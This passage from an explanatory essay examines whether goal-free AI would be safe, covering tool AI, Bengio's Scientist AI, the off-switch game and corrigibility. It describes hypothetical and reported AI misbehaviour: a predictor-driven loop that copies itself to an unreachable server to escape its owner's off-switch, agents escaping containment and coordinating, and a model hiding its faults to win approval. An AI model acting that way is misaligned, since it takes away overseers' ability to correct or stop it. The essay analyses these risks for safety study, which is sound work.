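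The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

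The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM argues that the measure has little to do with danger. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever be wrong, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In a reply, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of their writing overstated what the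 results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" but keeps the prediction about accidents.

The prediction goes further than the experiments, which mostly used tasks with a known right answer and gave the models little opportunity to pursue a different goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen objective. Some failures of current models are already fairly consistent. For example, one model took harmful actions in most runs of Anthropic's simulated security incident.

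The paper also supports Soares in one respect, by explaining that random errors usually build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. A system that reliably finishes long tasks must therefore be correcting its errors, which requires some target to correct toward.

The second premise is therefore true of systems that answer questions, but probably false of systems that carry out long projects on their own, because they have to pursue a goal for as long as the project lasts. None of these experiments shows that they must keep the goal after the project ends, but this is less reassuring as projects get longer. An agent assigned to run a company for a year has the usual reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off during that year.

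## Whether an AI built without goals would be safe

Systems that only answer questions are the best candidates for highly capable AI without goals. Several researchers have proposed limiting advanced AI to roughly that role. Their designs are the fairest test of the third premise, that a system that pursues no objective cannot do serious harm.

### Tools and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed "tool AI" as an alternative, modeled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

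Karnofsky divides what a program does into two steps. First, it calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. He argues that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all modern software, so they can leave the decision to act to people. If more data would improve the tool's results, it can recommend collecting more.

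Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the display step has a hidden problem. A very capable tool would give answers that people can't check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. People would want explanations they could follow, so the program would need a way to choose between them. If it chooses by predicting what the user will believe or do afterward, it is optimizing its effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient wants the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will die soon whatever happens, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

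A tool that scored treatments but never scored its own reports would avoid this failure. Drexler (2019) similarly argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can optimize advice for the results of following it without also optimizing it to persuade people. He adds that competition may favor systems with appealing messages anyway.

Drexler proposes getting general abilities from many bounded services instead of from one agent. In his example, a translation system turns one text into another, and then the job is over. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on the translation. Other services would design, build and test new services, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself. Developers could test each component separately and use independent systems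 to check one another's work.

Drexler's proposal allows some goals, since his services include agents with limited tasks. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services working together could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. His proposal is therefore better suited to long tasks that require goals, but it offers less support for building AI with no goals at all.

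### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, has the most detailed plan for AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed system, called the Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues hope scientists will use it for research and developers will use it to check the actions of AI agents.

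A second paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes how training might keep goals out. Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor Q estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where D is the training data. The right-hand side is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y after starting from fixed initial assumptions and taking all the data into account.

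The first safeguard concerns the data. If a novel contains a robot that begs not to be switched off, an ordinary language model learns to continue the speech. The Scientist AI's data would record only that an author wrote those words, and the system would have to explain why. Whenever a source makes a claim, the system must also consider that the source may have made it because it is true. Users could then find out how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what people tend to say about it.

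The second safeguard is that the consequences of a system's answers don't affect its training. Many chatbots learn partly from human approval, which rewards flattery as well as accuracy. Bengio and his co-authors train the predictor on a fixed data set, and they don't let developers choose between versions of it by how well each one did after release.

They then derive a limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by accident:

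P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favors some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

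The argument for a small R is that serious deception takes many coordinated false answers, which a random predictor would almost never produce. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the consequences of an answer, whereas the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. But a predictor might still develop an internal process with its own aims if that helped it predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors, so the predictor's safety depends on training not favoring that pattern by accident.

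The proof also covers less than the title might suggest, because it leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built around the predictor. It measures danger by what could be predicted from the available data, and those data may not reveal every hazard.

So far, the Scientist AI is mostly a plan. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. The 2026 paper states what the data-processing step must achieve but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. In November 2026, the experimental work on LawZero's research page was a study of whether existing open models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations.

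Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that uses its AI without goals to block harmful actions by other companies' goal-directed models.

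### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even if the Scientist AI works exactly as intended, someone can build an agent out of it. Imagine an accurate predictor with no goals, and a shop owner who wants to double sales by December. The owner writes a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Describe the shop's current situation to the predictor.
2. Give it twenty possible next steps, which an ordinary chatbot can write, and get the probability that sales will double after each.
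3. Carry out the step with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description and start again.

In the first round, advertising scores 31% and cutting prices scores 24%, so the program buys advertisements. If the website rejects them, the next description includes the rejection, and a different step scores highest. The program keeps pursuing its target after every setback, which is all that Soares means by wanting something. But the predictor could equally well estimate the chance of halving sales, and the loop itself contains no information about shops.

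Suppose the owner sometimes pauses the program at weekends, and one of the twenty steps is to copy the program to a server that the owner can't reach. The predictor correctly estimates a 44% chance of success with the copy, compared with 41% for the best alternative, because the copy would keep working through the weekend. The program therefore makes the copy and escapes its off-switch, even though no part of it has survival as a goal.

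The obvious remedy is to have the predictor estimate the probability that each step causes serious harm, and to reject any step whose probability exceeds a limit. Bengio and his co-authors include a check of this kind. It could stop the copying if the owner thought to count losing control of the program as a harm. But a person who stole the predictor could delete the check.

Having a person between the AI's answer and the action helps only if that person understands the plan. If an employee carries out every recommendation without understanding it, the result is the same as in step 3, but slower.

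Such loops are easy to write. *AI may pursue goals*, an introductory text from AISafety.info, which Miles founded, points out that people can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep proposing actions. Coding agents such as Claude Code already put a language model in a loop with tools. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described the same progression in office automation, in which the administrator lets a program act with as little human input as possible once it answers a question reliably.

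### Why developers build agents anyway

Like that administrator, most businesses want to save time. A machine that needs one second per step finishes a thousand-step job in about 17 minutes, but if a person spends a minute approving each step, the approvals alone take about 17 hours. Karnofsky thought tools were the natural form for software because nearly all software already worked that way. Yudkowsky countered that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first displaying a suggestion, and that trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

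The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have a second advantage, because acting helps them learn and think. An agent can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and which calculations to spend more time on. A tool that has to work with whatever people give it will tend to fall behind, even at answering questions.

Drexler disagrees about the most dangerous kind of agent, a self-modifying one with open-ended goals. He argues that it would add little, because a wide range of services could do everything customers want. He may be right about open-ended goals, but his argument doesn't apply to agents that run a company for a year, which customers have obvious uses for. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. By September 2026, Bengio was describing incidents in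 which agents had escaped containment and worked together toward goals nobody had specified (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*).

Karnofsky considered whether people would race to build agents to gain power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore whatever theory of safe goals researchers had developed, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair answer to his critics at the institute, but it means the safety of tool AI depends on stopping everyone else from building agents, which developers can't do by leaving goals out of their own systems.

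### Harm without a goal in the machine

Even if nobody builds the loop, a person with bad intentions can supply the goal and carry out the plan by hand. An accurate answer about how to make a pathogen spread more easily is dangerous because it is accurate. A predictor with no goals has no reason of its own to withhold that answer, though a guardrail could block such questions. Drexler expects advanced services to help defenders as well as attackers, but he doesn't claim that the two effects will cancel out.

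Predictions can also do harm by changing what they predict. Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure really is 5%. If it publishes 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the harmless one.

If developers rewarded a system for how its published forecasts turned out, training could favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict. The Scientist AI's training rule is supposed to prevent this. The 2025 paper also suggests having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence. That removes any benefit from manipulation, but publishing the forecast could still start a bank run. In the 2026 version, separate code chooses between self-consistent forecasts,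 meaning those that would hold true once published, using stated criteria that people can audit. Someone still has to write those criteria, which in the bank example would include a preference that the bank survive.

Harm can also build up through ordinary use of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers. If AI does most of this work, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power, even though no machine has tried to take it. Each replacement may look sensible at the time, and an organization that refuses may lose to one that goes ahead.

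This argument is based on incentives, not measurements. Voters could respond while they still have influence, for instance by taxing AI profits and sharing the proceeds. AI that only gave advice would slow the process, because people would still have to do the work. But people who always followed the advice would have little say in decisions, even if they kept their jobs.

The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Designing AI without goals would help most against the danger that worries Russell and Miles, a machine that deceives people or resists correction to serve its own goals. It would do little about misuse or the loss of bargaining power, and it would help with self-fulfilling forecasts only where the system might otherwise learn to exploit them.

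### Changing the goal instead of removing it

Some researchers accept that useful machines will have goals and look for a goal that makes them safe to correct. Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out what this uncertainty implies for off-switches.

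Suppose a robot is considering whether to prune an old tree. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would like the result, which would be worth 10, and a 30% chance that the owner would hate it, which would be worth −15. It has three options:

- If it prunes the tree at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces its plan and leaves the off-switch alone, the owner will stop it only if they would hate the result. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

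The robot does best by letting the owner decide. In general, if U is the value of the action to the owner,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of waiting for an owner who knows what they want, and the right side is the better of acting at once and switching off. The coffee robot sees no such benefit because it is certain that fetching coffee is right, so a person reaching for the switch tells it nothing.

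The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong choice more than about 39% of the time, this robot does better by pruning without waiting. That limit falls as the robot learns. Once the robot is 99% sure that the owner would like the pruning, an error rate of about 1.5% makes waiting the worse option. This becomes a problem if the robot has confidently misunderstood the owner's preferences, because it would then ignore the switch when people most needed it.

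Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, tries to avoid this in *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 essay series. He proposes that the machine's only goal should be corrigibility, which means keeping its human operators able to understand, correct and control it. Russell's robot defers because the owner's decision gives it information, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. Harms's machine would let its operators switch it off even if it were sure they were making a mistake.

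He insists on a single goal because a machine that also wanted to cure cancer might give up some human control to get the cure sooner. He also hopes that small errors in training would not ruin the result, since a machine that mostly wanted to be correctable would help its operators find and fix them. This hope fails if training produces something that only resembles deference, such as a desire for the operators' approval, which a machine could satisfy by hiding its faults. Even if training worked perfectly, the operators could still misuse the machine, because it would defer to them completely.
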